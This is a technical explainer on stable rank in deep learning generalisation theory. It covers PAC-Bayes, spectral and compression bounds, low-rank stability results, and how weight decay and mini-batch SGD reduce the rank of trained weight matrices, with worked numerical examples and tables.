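Halving every stable rank multiplies the term by 0.71, the square root of one half. Cutting every spectral norm by a tenth multiplies it by 0.9⁵, or 0.59, because the spectral norms are multiplied across layers while the stable ranks are only added. Shrinking all the weights by a tenth would not lower the bound, because the margins would also shrink by a factor of 0.59, and the bound at the new margin of 5.9 would again be 1,159. To get the reduction, the network has to reach a margin of 10 with smaller spectral norms.

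Such large numbers arise because the proof allows very little noise in the weights. In this example σ is about 0.0000015 and a typical weight is about 0.017, so the noise is roughly one part in 11,000. The proof allows so little because it has to assume that each layer's noise and signal both point in the direction that the next layer stretches most. This rarely happens in all five layers with real inputs, so a real network may tolerate far more noise.

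No choice of weights would make the bound useful for a network of this size. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) point out in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* that the bound has a minimum, because every stable rank is at least 1. The ratio of the largest possible output to the margin γ must also be at least one half, because otherwise no training example can have a margin above γ and *L*(γ) is 100%. With the stable ranks and this ratio at their minimums, the complexity term for 5 layers, 512 neurons and 60,000 examples is still about 1.4.

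Older bounds based on the number of weights are tighter here. Without logarithmic factors, the one that Neyshabur and colleagues use for comparison is √(*d*²*h*²/*m*), or about 10, while their own is 414. In the most favourable case, where the largest possible output is about the size of the margin, their bound is tighter than the older one if the stable ranks are below *h*/*d*, which is 102 here. An untrained square Gaussian layer of this width has a stable rank of 128, which is too high. In this network, the largest possible output is 89.6 times the margin, so the stable ranks would have to be below 0.013, which is impossible because a stable rank is at least 1.

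When the spectral norms exceed 1, their product grows with depth and loosens the bound further. For example, 50 layers with a spectral norm of 1.1 each have a product of about 117. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, give this as the usual reason why such bounds are uninformative. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) describes them as too large by orders of magnitude and instead gets bounds below 1 by compressing the networks.

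### Related bounds

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, had already proved a bound with the same product of spectral norms but a different ratio. They take the length of each row of a weight matrix, which holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and add up the lengths. Dividing this sum by the spectral norm gives a ratio *q* for each layer. Their spectral complexity is

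*R* = (product of spectral norms) × (*q*₁^(2/3) + … + *q_d*^(2/3))^(3/2)

and the bound adds a term proportional to *B* · *R* · ln(*h*) / (γ√*m*) to the training term. (It actually uses the root-mean-square length of the training inputs, which is at most *B*.) The proof is also different. It counts how many networks one needs so that every network within given norm limits has a close match among them on the training inputs. A smaller count means a simpler class of networks.

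The square of *q* lies between the stable rank and *h* times the stable rank. For a given stable rank, it is larger when the weights are spread more evenly over the neurons. For example, a 512 × 512 matrix with equal, nonzero entries and one with a single nonzero row both have a stable rank of 1, but *q*² is 512 for the first and 1 for the second. Stable rank does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the singular values.

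If all rows are equally long and all layers are alike, the two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors, and both give 414 in the worked example. If a quarter of the neurons in each layer carried all the weight, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues would halve to 207 with stable rank unchanged. Bartlett and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, the PAC-Bayes bound is never better than theirs and can be derived from it. Neyshabur and colleagues agree, and present their simpler proof as the main advance. The PAC-Bayes bound, which contains stable rank, is therefore weaker but easier to interpret.

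Golowich and colleagues proved that limiting only the spectral norms is not enough for a bound that doesn't grow with width. Under that limit alone, the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels, can be as large as *B* times the product of the spectral norms times √(*h*/*m*). Some other measure of the matrices has to replace the √*h*, but it need not be stable rank. Bartlett and colleagues proved a lower bound that contains the product of spectral norms but not the row-length ratio, so nobody has shown that the ratio is necessary. According to Nong and Ledent, lower bounds of this kind mostly reflect how large the outputs can get, and don't cover networks with spectral norms around 1 or loss functions with a maximum value.

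In more recent bounds, stable rank is one member of a family of quantities. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, divide every singular value by the largest one, raise the results to a power *p*, and add them up. With *p* = 2 the sum is the stable rank, and as *p* approaches 0 it approaches the ordinary rank. For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 1.375 at *p* = 2, 2 at *p* = 1, and 4 in the limit. A lower *p* gives a larger sum but weakens the influence of the spectral norms, whose product enters the bound raised to the power *p*/(*p* + 2). One can choose the best *p* for each layer after training. For a deep network with large spectral norms, it may be well below 2, and the relevant quantity is then different from the stable rank.

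Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, extend this approach to a simplified transformer, the architecture of most language models. They choose *p* separately for the attention and feed-forward matrices of each layer. On small versions of the language model BERT, the main factor in their bound grew more slowly with depth and width than that of an earlier bound. This result does not show that stable rank in particular is the measure to use for language models.

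### When does a lower stable rank lower the bound?

Suppose that all *d* layers have spectral norm *s* and stable rank *r*. Leaving out the factors that don't depend on the weights, the square of the complexity term is

*s*²ᵈ · *d* · *r* / γ²

If *s* and γ stay the same, this falls in proportion to *r*. That is the argument for "lower is better".

But the squared Frobenius norm *F*² equals *s*²*r*, so stable rank can't change without changing at least one of the two norms. If the Frobenius norm stays the same, *s*² is *F*²/*r*, and substituting it gives

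*F*²ᵈ · *d* · *r*¹⁻ᵈ / γ²

With more than one layer, the power of *r* is negative, so the bound rises as stable rank falls. In the worked example, halving every stable rank while keeping the Frobenius norms fixed raises each spectral norm from 2 to 2.83. Their product rises from 32 to 181, and the complexity term rises from 1,159 to about 4,640.

Another bound, from Golowich and colleagues, is proportional to √*d* times the product of the Frobenius norms and has no separate stable rank term. The table shows how halving every stable rank changes the two bounds for a five-layer network with the margin unchanged.

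| What stays the same | Bound of Neyshabur and colleagues | Bound of Golowich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norms | × 0.71 | × 0.18 |
| Frobenius norms | × 4 | × 1 |

Real training need not keep either norm constant. At fixed margins, halving every layer's stable rank lowers the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues only if each spectral norm rises by a factor of less than 2^(1/(2*d*)), which is about 7% for 5 layers and 1.7% for 20. In the layer that Martin and Mahoney followed on CIFAR-10, the stable rank halved while the Frobenius norm stayed nearly constant, so the spectral norm rose by about 40%. If every layer of a five-layer network did the same, the margins would have to grow more than fourfold for the bound to fall.

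In a ReLU network without bias terms, one can rescale any layer to have any norm, and the margin changes by the same factor. The question of which norm stays fixed is therefore a question about how the margins scale. A lower stable rank lowers the bound if the margins scale with the product of the spectral norms, but raises it if they scale with the product of the Frobenius norms.

*On the Impact of Stable Ranks in Deep Nets* (Georgiev, Franken and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to worry about the second possibility. It studies very wide networks with random weights of a chosen spectral norm and stable rank. In each layer, the squared length of the signal is proportional to *s*²*r*, the squared Frobenius norm. Halving every stable rank in five such layers therefore makes the outputs 5.7 times shorter. If the margins shrank by the same factor, the bound would rise fourfold instead of falling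 by 29%. The paper describes the trade-off as a linear improvement in the bound's stable-rank term against a loss, exponential in depth, in how much the network can bend and stretch its inputs. Trained networks can avoid this because training can align each layer's strongest direction with the signal that matters for the task. The theorem accounts for this alignment only through the margins, which are measured after training.

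There is even a bound that is lowest when stable rank is highest. *Koopman-based generalization bound* (Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues, 2023) represents each layer by its effect on functions of the layer's output. For a square matrix with a largest singular value of 1, the factor that depends on the weights is one divided by the square root of the product of all the singular values. This factor equals 1 for an orthogonal matrix, whose stable rank is its full width, but grows quickly as singular values fall below 1. If half of the singular values of a 512 × 512 matrix are 1 and the rest are 0.5, the stable rank is still 320, but the factor is 2¹²⁸. The theory also requires smooth, invertible activation functions, which excludes the ordinary ReLU.

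Hashimoto and colleagues note that their result does not contradict the earlier ones, since all of them are upper limits on the error. A low limit guarantees a small error, but the error can also be small when the limit is high. Low stable rank could therefore lead to good generalisation without being necessary for it. They suggest using their bound for the layers near the input, where earlier experiments found high ranks, and a low-rank bound for the layers near the output.

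### What an uninformative bound can suggest about rankings

The theorem does not imply that a network with a complexity term of 820 generalises better than one with 1,159, because it only sets an upper limit on each network's generalisation gap. Even if the limits were informative, two networks with limits of 30% and 20% could have actual gaps of 5% and 15%.

For the ranking to be right, the bound would have to exceed the true gap by roughly the same factor in every network. That factor could be in the thousands, because it would cancel in any comparison. This may hold for networks of the same shape trained on the same data, because their bounds share the unknown constant and the factors for depth, width, input length and sample size. Sanyal and colleagues grant that these bounds usually have "minimal practical utility" but treat them as a source of hypotheses about which quantities to control.

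There is less reason for this hope when the size of the network or training set varies. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with 5 layers of width 1,024 on handwritten digits from MNIST until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of examples *m* grew, the test error fell roughly as *m*^−0.43, but both the PAC-Bayes bound and that of Bartlett and colleagues grew at least as fast as *m*^0.68. At these rates, ten times as many examples would lower the error by 63% but make the bounds at least 4.8 times as large. The bounds grew because the product of the spectral norms increased in proportion to *m*, which outweighed the √*m* in the denominator. These networks were trained on one example per step, and the mismatch was smaller with larger batches. Width causes a similar problem. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural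 Networks* (Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that existing bounds rose in wider networks even as test error fell.

When the sizes are the same, the bound's ranking of networks depends on the product of the spectral norms, the sum of the stable ranks and the margin. Stable rank often has the smallest influence. Raising the average stable rank from 15 to 25 increases the complexity term by 29%. In a five-layer network, a 5% increase in every spectral norm has about the same effect. Ranking networks by stable rank alone reproduces the bound's ranking only if the other two quantities hardly vary or happen to vary with it.

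Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and again with random labels, which a network can memorise but not generalise from. The two networks had similar margins, but after division by the spectral complexity, the margins of the network with random labels were clearly smaller, as they should be if the bound tracks generalisation. The product of the spectral norms also correlated closely with the gap between test and training error during training, until the gap levelled off and the product kept growing. But when they replaced the row lengths in their ratio with the Frobenius norm or the sum of absolute weights, the results hardly changed. Most of the bound's success therefore seems to come from the spectral norms and margins, and the experiments give little evidence that stable rank would predict generalisation without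 them.

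## Does a low-rank network generalise because it can be compressed?

If every weight matrix in a network has low rank, the network can be described with far fewer numbers, and this gives a provable limit on how much worse it does on new data than on its training data. Low stable rank isn't enough for this argument, because a 512 × 512 matrix with a stable rank of 20 may still have a rank of 512. Proofs that extend the argument to low stable rank add an assumption, either about the smaller singular values or about how closely the training inputs align with the directions that have the largest singular values.

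### Counting parameters

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) make this argument in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. Suppose a much smaller network *g* approximates a large trained network *f*, so that their scores differ by less than γ/2 on every training example. Then *g* correctly classifies every training example that *f* classifies with a margin above γ. There are relatively few networks as small as *g*, so it is unlikely that any of them does well on the training set by luck.

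If *g* has *q* weights with *v* possible values each, there are *v^q* such networks. For any one network chosen before the training data are drawn, the chance that its error on *m* training examples is more than *t* below its true error is at most exp(−2*mt*²). Adding these chances over all the networks shows that, with high probability, none of them has a generalisation gap much above √(*q* ln *v* / (2*m*)).

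Low rank reduces *q*. A 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 entries. If its rank is 20, it can be written as the product of a 512 × 20 matrix and a 20 × 512 matrix, which together have 20,480 entries, 7.8% as many. For width *h* and rank *k* the count is 2*hk*, so factoring reduces the count only if the rank is below half the width.

Suppose a network has five such layers and 60,000 training examples, and that rounding every weight to one of 16 values does no harm. The limit on the gap is 5.5 at full rank and 1.54 at rank 20. It falls below 1, and so becomes informative, at rank 8. At that rank the five layers take up 163,840 bits, while random labels for 60,000 images in ten classes contain about 199,000 bits, so the network almost certainly could not have memorised such labels.

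### From low stable rank to low rank

Applying this count to a trained matrix requires a good low-rank approximation. Arora and colleagues delete every singular value smaller than ε times the largest, σ₁, which causes an error of at most ε relative to the spectral norm. Each remaining singular value adds at least ε²σ₁² to the squared Frobenius norm, which equals *r*σ₁², where *r* is the stable rank. At most *r*/ε² singular values therefore remain.

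With *r* = 20 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 2,000 directions, but the layer has only 512. Compression is guaranteed to reduce the number of weights only if we accept an error of about 28%.

Some matrices are this hard to approximate. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and 511 of 0.193 has a stable rank of about 20, but any approximation with fewer than 512 directions has an error of at least 0.193.

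| Singular values (512 × 512) | Stable rank | Limit from *r*/ε² | Directions needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 equal, the rest 0 | 20 | 2,000 | 20 |
| One of 1, 511 of 0.193 | 20 | 2,000 | 512 |
| 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, … | 6.8 | 681 | 99 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 1.64 | 164 | 9 |

The third matrix has a lower stable rank than the first but needs five times as many directions, so a matrix with a lower stable rank can be less compressible.

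The argument works with an added assumption about the smaller singular values. If the *j*-th singular value is at most *j*^(−α) times the largest, then at most ε^(−1/α) directions matter for an error of ε. For a 10% error, that is at most 100 directions if α is ½ and 10 if α is 1. Ledent and colleagues use a limit on the sum of the *p*-th powers of the relative singular values, which also works if *p* is below 2. The number of directions is then at most that sum divided by ε^*p*.

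In a deep network ε usually has to be much smaller than 0.1, because this proof makes the same worst-case assumption about later layers as the PAC-Bayes proof. For the five-layer example in the previous section, the formula of Arora and colleagues gives ε = 1/1,344, so *r*/ε² is 36 million directions per layer. Converting these directions into weights and putting the total into the counting formula gives the PAC-Bayes bound again, up to constants and logarithms. The PAC-Bayes bound is therefore a parameter count, but the count for a layer can be far larger than the number of weights in it.

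Arora and colleagues nevertheless call the sum of the stable ranks a natural measure of the layers' "true parameter count", and Georgiev and colleagues describe stable rank in similar terms. The description fits a spectrum that drops sharply after the first few values, like the one in the first row of the table, but not the spectrum in the second row.

### Resistance to noise

Arora and colleagues get a better count by measuring how much of an error remains after the later layers. They add independent normal noise to each coordinate of an input *x* to a weight matrix *W*, with a standard deviation equal to the length of *x*. The noise sensitivity is the average squared length of the resulting change in the output, divided by the squared length of the output without noise.

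The change in the output is *W* times the noise. Each noisy coordinate contributes, on average, the squared length of one column of *W* times the squared length of *x*. The squared column lengths add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so

noise sensitivity = ‖*W*‖²_F · ‖*x*‖² / ‖*Wx*‖²

where ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x* and ‖*W*‖_F the Frobenius norm. The output is never longer than σ₁‖*x*‖, and substituting that length gives ‖*W*‖²_F / σ₁², which is the stable rank. Noise sensitivity is therefore never below stable rank. The two are equal only if *x* lies along the top singular direction, or in the space spanned by the top directions if several singular values tie for largest.

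A matrix with singular values 4 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.06. Its noise sensitivity is also 1.06 for an input along the strong direction, but it is 17 for an input along the weak direction and 2 for an even mixture of the two. In a layer with 512 input dimensions, an input that the matrix stretches by the root-mean-square amount over all directions has a noise sensitivity of 512, whatever the stable rank. A layer with a low stable rank can therefore resist noise, but whether it does depends on the direction of its inputs.

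To measure this, Arora and colleagues define the layer cushion μ, for which 1/μ² is the highest noise sensitivity among the training inputs to the layer. A stable rank of 20 means that the cushion is at most 0.22, but it can be much lower. (The log-alignment ratio is another function of noise sensitivity.)

### Compressing with random matrices

Deleting singular values produces an error that might point in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. Arora and colleagues therefore compress in another way:

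1. Before looking at the data, draw *k* random matrices with entries of +1 and −1.
2. Multiply each random matrix by the weight matrix, entry by entry, and add up the products. This gives *k* numbers, which are all that one has to store.
3. To rebuild the layer, multiply each random matrix by its number and take the average.

The error now behaves much like random noise, so later layers amplify it less than the signal, provided that the signal lies mostly along the directions they stretch most. The rebuilt matrix generally has full rank. This compression relies on the network's resistance to noise and doesn't require the weight matrix to be close to low rank.

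The proof also needs three properties of the rest of the network. The interlayer cushion μ→ is the counterpart of μ for the combined effect of several layers, capped at 1/√*h*. The activation contraction *c* is the largest factor by which the ReLU shortens a layer's output. Finally, the network has to respond almost linearly to the noise. Up to constants and logarithms, the error of the compressed network on new data is then at most

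*L*(γ) + √( *c*² *d*² · max‖*f*(*x*)‖² · Σ 1/(μᵢ² μᵢ→²) / (γ² *m*) )

where *L*(γ) is again the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less, *d* is the number of layers, and the maximum is over the training examples. The length of the actual output replaces the largest possible output, and noise sensitivity replaces stable rank. Since 1/μ² is at least the stable rank and 1/μ→² at least *h*, a layer of width 512 with a stable rank of 20 contributes at least 10,240 to the sum. That is half the number of weights in the rank-20 factorisation, so the count that stable rank suggests is roughly the best case.

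Arora and colleagues tested this on VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier that reached 92.45% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they injected noise a tenth as long as a layer's input, its relative size fell rapidly in the layers above. They also worked out an effective number of parameters for each layer, leaving out depth, constants and logarithms:

| Layer | Weights | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
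| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 |

The later layers compress to between 1% and 3% of their size, but layers 4 and 6 don't compress at all. The bound is many orders of magnitude lower than the earlier ones, the lowest of which was about 10¹⁵. It still can't be used to estimate the error, because layers 4 and 6 alone have 4.1 million effective parameters and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. In the five-layer example, the omitted factors would also multiply the parameter count by more than 33,000.

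The measure was a reasonably good guide to which network generalises better. Arora and colleagues trained AlexNet with the correct labels and again with shuffled ones, and the network trained with correct labels had larger cushions and smaller contraction. During the training of VGG-19, the bound and the test error both kept improving after the training error had reached almost zero, though not to the same extent. These results support a measure that uses the training inputs, but they do not show whether stable rank would have done as well.

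### From the compressed network to the original

There is a gap in the argument so far, which Arora and colleagues point out: the guarantee covers *g*, while people use *f*. The two agree on the training examples but might disagree on new ones. (Deleting singular values avoids the problem, because the error it causes is small for every input of limited length.)

Limiting the average difference between *f* and *g* on new data would fix this, but it normally brings back the complexity of the full network. Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, avoid most of that complexity by considering only pairs of networks whose outputs are already close on average. When the singular values decline as a power law, the number of examples their bound requires is proportional to the network's width, whereas the number of weights grows with the square of the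 width. The power-law assumption is the same kind that fixed the low-rank approximation, and they report that experiments on trained networks support it. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, later extended the bounds of Arora and colleagues to the original network.

It is harder to say whether compressibility is the *reason* a network generalises. These theorems show that strong enough compression is sufficient for a small generalisation gap, but the compression in the examples above is not strong enough.

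### Bounds that use rank directly

More recent work puts rank into the bound without compressing anything. Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, use the exact rank. They limit the Gaussian complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can match random normal noise. A chain of matrices can't have a higher rank than its lowest-rank member, and with this fact they keep the rank factors of different layers from multiplying. For *d* layers of width *h* and rank *k*, their bound is proportional to

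(product of spectral norms) × *C*₁^*d* × *d* · *k* · √(*h*/*m*)

The corresponding factor in the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues is √(*d*³*kh*/*m*). Without *C*₁, the new bound is lower only if the rank is below the number of layers. For a network with five layers of width 512 and rank 20, the new bound is twice as high. Ledent and colleagues state that *C*₁ is at least 11, which multiplies the bound for this network by at least another 161,000. Pinto and colleagues suspect that this factor is an artefact of their proof.

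Exact rank is also the wrong quantity for most trained networks, because their weight matrices nearly always have full rank. With *k* = 512, the bound is no tighter when the singular values decline quickly. Deleting the small singular values first would lower the rank, but the guarantee would again be about a compressed network.

Ledent and colleagues use approximate rank. In their proof, they split each weight matrix at a threshold on its singular values. They count parameters for the directions above the threshold and use the Frobenius norm to bound the rest, which works because the remaining singular values are small. They keep both parts, so the guarantee applies to the original network. The exponent *p* controls the balance between the two parts.

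At *p* = 0, where only the exact rank counts, the number of training examples needed grows as width × rank × depth². Ignoring constants and logarithms, five layers of width 512 and rank 20 need 256,000 examples, compared with 6.6 million when one counts every weight. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds remain uninformative for large networks and that small networks don't always have low-rank weights. They add that most of the evidence for low rank concerns the layers' outputs, which can be low-rank even when the weights are not.

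In Sakai and Imaizumi's transformer bound, a smaller *p* reduces the effect of depth. The bound contains *C* to the power *dp*/(*p* + 2), where *d* is the number of layers and *C* is the factor by which each layer amplifies a change in the worst case. For *C* = 2 and 12 layers, this term is 64 at *p* = 2, 16 at *p* = 1, and 1 at *p* = 0.

A layer of rank one passes on only a single number, so everything after it is a function of one variable. Pinto and colleagues show that the later layers then add little to the bound. They connect this with neural collapse, a pattern late in training in which the examples of each class cluster around a common point. The collapsed layers have rank one when there are two classes, but they have rank nine when there are ten, so the result no longer applies.

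### Stability with a low-rank layer

Rank-one layers also matter in an argument based on stability, which doesn't involve counting networks. A training method is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the trained network's predictions, and stable methods have small generalisation gaps. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) studies networks without bias terms that fit labels of −1 and +1 exactly, using the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

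El Harzli and colleagues prove that if one layer is nearly rank one, the output of the whole network is stable whenever a single number is stable. That number is the component of the earlier layers' output along the nearly rank-one layer's top input direction.

The reason is easiest to see when the rank is one. The later layers then receive a single number, which they can only multiply by one constant if it is positive and by another if it is negative. Training again with one example replaced may change these constants, but both networks have to produce the same labels on the examples they share, which keeps one network's constants close to the other's. Minimising the weights also keeps the number away from zero on the training examples, because a tiny number would require large weights in the later layers.

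"Nearly rank one" is a strict condition here, because the ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm (El Harzli and colleagues' definition of stable rank, which leaves the ratio unsquared) has to approach 1 as the training set grows. One step of the proof also seems to be wrong. For a ratio of 1.01, it takes the norm of everything outside the top direction to be about 1% of the total, but the correct figure is about 14%, since √(1.01² − 1) ≈ 0.14. With this correction, the network should still become stable as the data grow, but more slowly than stated.

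A counterexample shows what can happen without such a layer. The network has three layers, with two neurons in each hidden layer, and two training examples, (0, 1/10) with label −1 and (1/2, 0) with label +1. Replacing the second example with (1/4, 0) changes the output at (1/2, 0) from 1 to 2, while the component along the second layer's top direction stays the same. Before the replacement, that layer has a stable rank of only 1.34, which would count as extremely low in any experiment on real networks. The guarantee about the output therefore fails, but the classification error doesn't change because the predicted class is the same both times.

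Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee can be weak. For eight layers with Frobenius norms of at most 2, where the sixth is the low-rank layer, the main term allows the output to change about 16,000 times as much as the single number does. Existing theory guarantees a suitable layer only in very deep networks. With the same norms, getting the ratio within 1% of 1 takes a network about 70 times as deep as one that can already fit the data.

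Experiments suggest that real networks need less depth than this. El Harzli and colleagues trained eight-layer networks of width 100 on two-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. As the training set grew, the single number and the full output became stable at about the same rate, and the stable rank of the layers fell. No one has yet proved why the early layers should be stable.

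## Why does training lower stable rank?

Training starts from random weights, which have a high stable rank, and adds updates that mostly concentrate on a few directions. Stable rank falls as the accumulated updates come to outweigh the starting weights. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, speeds this up. The optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into updates, affects how concentrated the updates are. Two networks can therefore differ in stable rank because they were trained differently, even if they generalise equally well.

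### Weight decay with mini-batches

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) derive a limit on the rank of trained weight matrices in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*. They study mini-batch gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random batch of training examples. The gradient is a table showing the rate at which the loss changes with each weight.

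In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example has rank one. Each entry is the derivative of the loss with respect to one of the layer's outputs, multiplied by the value of one of its inputs. If the derivatives are 2 and −1 and the inputs are 1 and 3, the rows of the gradient are (2, 6) and (−1, −3), which are multiples of (1, 3). The average gradient over a batch therefore has rank at most the batch size.

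Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With a step size of η and an average batch gradient *G*, each update is

new *W* = (1 − 2ηλ) · old *W* − η*G*

The old *W* came from the same formula one step earlier. Substituting it in, and repeating this for *k* steps, gives

*W* = (1 − 2ηλ)ᵏ · (*W* from *k* steps ago) − η · (weighted sum of the last *k* gradients)

The first part is a shrunken copy of the old weights. The second has a rank of at most the batch size times *k*. If the norm of *W* has levelled off, as it did in the networks that Galanti and colleagues checked, *W* differs from the second part by at most (1 − 2ηλ)ᵏ times the norm of *W*. This also limits stable rank, because if the difference is 10% of the Frobenius norm, the stable rank is at most 1.01 times the batch size times *k*.

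The argument needs no assumptions about the data, but with ordinary settings the limit is far too high to be useful. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, the old weights shrink by a factor of 0.9999 per step, so they take about 23,000 steps to fall to a tenth of their size. The limit on the rank is then 23,000 with one example per batch and 2.9 million with 128, while most layers have a few thousand singular values at most. The limit is even weaker for convolutional layers because each position of the kernel on the image can add one to the rank, so a single image can give a 64 × 576 kernel a gradient with the full rank of 64.

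Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is generally loose, but note that it does not grow with the network's width. To get a limit smaller than the width, they trained a network with layers of 10,000 neurons, using batches of 6 and a weight decay of 0.008, 16 times the value above. Even then, they had to allow an error of at least 30%.

The limit is so loose because it counts every gradient as a new direction, whereas real gradients overlap heavily. The formula still shows that decay lowers stable rank only by shrinking the starting weights while the gradients keep renewing their own contribution. Decay alone multiplies the whole matrix by a number, which leaves stable rank unchanged. In the earlier example, where training adds one strong direction to a Gaussian matrix, the stable rank was about 47. It falls to about 1.6 if decay shrinks the starting weights to a tenth of their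 size while the gradients keep the new direction at full strength.

An earlier argument, from Galanti and Poggio (2022) in *SGD Noise and Implicit Low-Rank Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, doesn't require counting steps. If the gradient *G* and the decay term 2λ*W* cancel on some batch, then 2λ*W* = −*G*, so the rank of *W* is at most the batch size. If they leave a remainder, the distance from *W* to some matrix of at most that rank is no more than the remainder's norm divided by 2λ. With λ = 0.0005, this bound is 1,000 times the remainder's norm, so a matrix with a Frobenius norm of 20 is guaranteed to be within 10% only if the remainder's norm is below 0.002.

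*Towards Better Generalization* (2024) assumes that the terms cancel on every batch and concludes that the weight matrix of a two-layer network has rank at most two. It notes that the assumption may be unrealistic and adds a version of the result for approximate cancellation. Galanti and Poggio had already proved that, in a ReLU network with one output and no normalisation, the terms can cancel exactly on every batch only if the network always outputs zero or all the training inputs lie on one line.

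### Measured ranks

The formula suggests rank should fall with smaller batches, larger steps and stronger weight decay. Galanti and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and changing one setting at a time. They counted the singular values greater than a thousandth of the largest and averaged the count over layers. The average changed in the predicted direction for all three settings. Without weight decay, batch size hardly affected it. They found similar trends in fully connected networks, in the convolutional network VGG-16 and in a small vision transformer.

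These counts can include many tiny singular values that hardly affect stable rank. However, Galanti and colleagues also plotted the singular values and found that smaller batches made the large ones larger and the small ones smaller, which suggests that smaller batches lower stable rank too.

The trend with batch size may have a second cause. Every ResNet-18 network trained for 500 passes through the data, but one pass takes 391 steps with batches of 128 and 3,125 with batches of 16. At the same step size and decay, training with the smaller batches applies weight decay eight times as often, which can remove more of the starting weights. An experiment with equal numbers of steps would separate this effect from the effect of each gradient's lower rank.

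Galanti and Poggio predicted that computing every update from the whole training set would not reduce rank, unless the training set was very small. Later measurements are evidence against this. *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* describes five-layer networks trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using all 5,108 training examples at every step. The hidden layers started as orthogonal matrices with a stable rank of 256. After 4,000 steps with AdamW, an optimiser with weight decay, the average stable rank of layers 2 to 5 had fallen to about 6 or 7, where it stayed.

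Batch size can't explain this fall, because a limit of 5,108 doesn't restrict a matrix with only 256 singular values. The fading of the starting weights can explain part of it. Weight decay multiplied the weights by 0.999 at each step, which leaves only 1.8% of the starting weights after 4,000 steps. This doesn't explain why the sum of so many gradients has such a low stable rank.

### Low rank without mini-batches

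*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, 2025) examines the points where training on the whole dataset with weight decay stops changing the weights. At these points, weight decay and the gradient cancel, so each weight matrix is proportional to the gradient summed over all examples. In a network with one output and no ReLUs, the output's sensitivity to each neuron is the same for every example. For a given layer, the columns of every example's gradient are therefore multiples of the same vector, so the summed gradient and the weight matrix both have rank one, whatever the data. This argument fails for networks with ReLUs because different examples activate different neurons.

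For nonlinear networks, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori prove a weaker result that requires activation functions smoother than the ordinary ReLU. It gives an upper bound on an average over layers of the ratio between the Frobenius and spectral norms, and the bound falls as weight decay increases. For five similar layers, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a training loss of 0.01, the bound allows a stable rank of about 500. This barely restricts a 512 × 512 matrix, whose stable rank cannot exceed 512.

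The effect is clearer in experiments on small networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons, trained on 1,000 artificial examples. Stronger weight decay lowered the average ratio even in networks that misclassified many of their training examples. A network can therefore have a low stable rank because of strong weight decay, even if it has learned little.

They also looked at six pretrained language models, including GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, and found ratios far below the dimensions of the matrices. This is weak evidence that training lowered the ratios, because they do not square the ratio, and a 4,096 × 4,096 Gaussian matrix with a stable rank of 1,024 already has an unsquared ratio of 32. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) varied the weight decay across four values from 0 to 0.001 in networks that predict numbers instead of classes, and associates low-rank weights with the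 strongest decay.

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, ask what the smallest weights that fit the data look like, regardless of how training finds them. Suppose that a ReLU network with *d* layers fits the data exactly, and that none of its layers has a Frobenius norm above *F*. Among all the deeper networks with *D* layers that also fit, take the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The theorem limits the harmonic mean, over its layers, of the Frobenius norm divided by the spectral norm:

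harmonic mean of the ratios ≤ *F*^(*d*/*D*)

The proof extends the shallower network with single-neuron layers that only pass a number on. This spreads the necessary amplification over more layers, so each layer can have a Frobenius norm of at most *F*^(*d*/*D*), which approaches 1 as *D* grows. The theorem also assumes that some input of length at most 1 has a target of at least 1, so the spectral norms must average at least 1. In a very deep network, the two norms are therefore nearly equal in most layers, which makes those layers nearly rank one.

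This version covers targets that are never negative. For two-class problems, the proof needs two neurons in each added layer because a single ReLU cannot pass on both positive and negative numbers. The limit on stable rank then approaches 2 instead of 1. The table gives both limits for *F* = 10 and *d* = 3, assuming all layers have the same stable rank.

| Layers in the deeper network | Limit, non-negative targets | Limit, two classes |
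|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 2.3 |

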